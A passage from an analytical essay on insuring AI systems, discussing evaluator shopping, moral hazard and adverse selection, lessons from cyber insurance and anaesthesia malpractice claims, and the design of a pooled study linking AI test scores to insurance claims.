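Separating the two roles creates a different problem, because applicants can then choose their evaluator. If an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing any one test, and results are independent, an applicant that tries three evaluators has a 49% chance of passing at least once. It can submit the pass and leave out the failures, as the retailer could with its best batch of refund requests. The application form should require every result from the past year, and evaluators should confirm the list directly with the insurer.

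Policyholders and insurers may also both prefer that insurers not examine policyholders' systems. Policyholders fear that an insurer will use their data against them in a dispute. Proeve, who was chief operating officer of a cyber insurance firm, adds that an insurer may face a claim itself if it finds a weakness in a policyholder's network and does nothing about it.

He proposes an independent body between the two, like a credit rating agency between borrowers and lenders. But borrowers usually pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous. CSIS recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Licensing would help with competence but would not settle who pays. If a group of insurers paid into a common fund and assigned evaluators at random, no applicant could reward a lenient evaluator.

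### How cover changes the risk

Moral hazard can still make an independent pre-sale test misleading after the sale. Suppose the accounting firm's AI system makes mistakes in 4% of its draft answers. Staff read every draft and catch half of the mistakes, so 2% of the answers that reach clients are wrong. After buying cover, the firm saves money by having staff read only half of the drafts, so 3% of the answers that reach clients are wrong and expected payments rise from $480,000 to $720,000. A new test of the AI system alone would still show a 4% error rate. The insurer has to test the answers that clients receive, or make the staff checks a condition of cover and verify that they continue.

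Adverse selection can also remain even if the insurer tests the model perfectly. Two firms might use the same AI system with the same error rate, while one serves employees with simple tax returns and the other serves companies that employ lawyers. If each firm has 120 harmed clients, and 5% make a claim at the first and 15% at the second, the insurer should expect 6 and 18 paid claims. A premium based on the average of 12 is a much better deal for the second firm. The insurer can ask about the clients, but the firm will still know more about recent complaints and near misses.

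CSIS considers this gap in knowledge the most basic obstacle to insuring AI and expects every other obstacle to become easier to overcome once someone closes it. That is probably true of obstacles such as poor safeguards and missing logs. It is less true of the legal questions in the Wolf River case, because neither Google nor an insurer knows what the court will decide.

### What cyber insurers learned

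Cyber insurance is the obvious comparison because it also began with little data and a fast-changing technology. According to CSIS, it took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let insurers reduce risk rather than only price it. CSIS also claims in the same paper that insurers' requirements determined corporate cybersecurity practice. Both claims could be true if insurers required precautions but relied on applicants' own statements that they had taken them.

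That is roughly what happened with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Proeve recalls that applicants ticked "yes" on the form but half the time had not set it up properly. He says the ransomware wave of 2020 and 2021 forced insurers to check. Many now scan clients' systems from outside, so CSIS seems to overstate the problem when it says that verification never developed. But an outside scan can find an open port or an expired certificate more easily than a badly configured login.

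False answers also hide how well a precaution works. Suppose 4% of companies without the second login step make a claim each year, compared with 1% of those that use it properly. If half of the companies that tick "yes" have set it up so badly that it does nothing, the claim rate among all those that tick "yes" is 2.5%. Used properly, the precaution prevents three quarters of claims, but the insurer would estimate from its records that it prevents only three eighths. An AI insurer that relied on a questionnaire about safeguards could make the same mistake and offer too small a discount for safeguards that work.

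Trout and colleagues acknowledge that most scholars doubt cyber insurers have reduced harm, and they cite Schwarcz and Wolff among others. One reason for doubt is that insurance can attract crime, since criminals may expect an insured company to pay a ransom more readily. Trout and colleagues are more optimistic, and their main evidence is the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the gap between the quarter of groups with the highest loss ratios and the quarter with the lowest widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that better underwriting and advice to clients led to fewer and smaller claims.

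Ranking insurers by loss ratio will show a gap between the best and worst even if all are equally skilled. If 20 insurers had the same average loss ratio and luck alone spread their results in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 22 points, the expected gap between the best five and the worst five would be about 53 points. In a more turbulent year, with a standard deviation of 30 points, it would be about 73. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more. Comparing the best and worst insurers would be much stronger evidence if the same ones came out ahead every year at similar prices. Trout and colleagues do add that Beazley and Corvus, which combine insurance with security services, report low loss ratios.

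In a survey of German businesses, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by 250% across the economy. The difference could be because insurers made their clients safer, because careful companies were more likely to buy insurance, or because insurers turned careless ones away.

The cyber market offers only partial evidence that insurers can learn to price a risk they cannot reduce. Premiums have swung widely, insurers pass about half of their premiums on to reinsurers, and a company with cyber insurance recovers only 28% of its losses from an average breach.

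### The missing study

Anaesthesia provides a better precedent for linking practice to claims. From the 1980s, US anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers pooled confidential files on closed claims to find out what had gone wrong, and used the results to set standards of care. Trout and colleagues report that insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the standards. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other improvements in medicine probably contributed. Because the files contain only cases that led to a claim, insurers can use them to identify a dangerous practice but not to estimate how often it does no harm.

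The study that would settle most of this dispute for AI has to start before anyone makes a claim. An independent body would record each system's failure rate on a random sample of real requests, the seriousness of the failures, the results of safeguard tests, the model version and the volume of use. It would lock these records before cover began, then follow all policyholders, including those that never claimed or that cancelled, until all claims had settled. The study would test whether the output measures predicted claims better than revenue, industry and past claims do on their own.

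Such a study needs many policyholders. Suppose 2% of them make a claim each year, 2.5% in the half with the worse test scores and 1.5% in the other half. Researchers would need to observe about 6,100 policyholders for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 3% and 1%, about 1,500 would be enough. Even if each of Armilla's 500 or so evaluations had covered a different insured system, a 2% rate would produce only about 10 claims a year. Policyholders that share a model would add less information than these figures assume, because their claims may come from the same flaw.

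Several insurers would therefore have to pool their data. Large cyber insurers formed a company to do this in 2021, and Trout and colleagues argue that AI insurers should find it easier. Sharing a hallucination rate exposes no personal information and doesn't help attackers, and a private dataset soon loses its value when the technology changes every few months. That pace also makes the study harder, since a link between scores and claims that held for this year's systems might not hold for their successors.

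Insurers' own decisions could hide a real link between test scores and losses. If they reject every applicant with a poor score, the study will contain only good scores and cannot show what poor ones predict. They could address this by accepting a random share of borderline applicants at a low coverage limit. Insurers may also make clients fix each weakness that a test reveals, in which case a test that found real dangers will appear to have raised false alarms. Recording each fix and repeating the test afterwards could address this.

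In the accounting example, 500 clients lose money each year and 50 make claims, but only 12 claims lead to a payment. The insurers could learn within months, from complaints and corrected tax returns, whether firms with worse test scores harm more clients. They could then use claims against human accountants to estimate how often such harm leads to a payment, and replace that estimate as AI claims settle.
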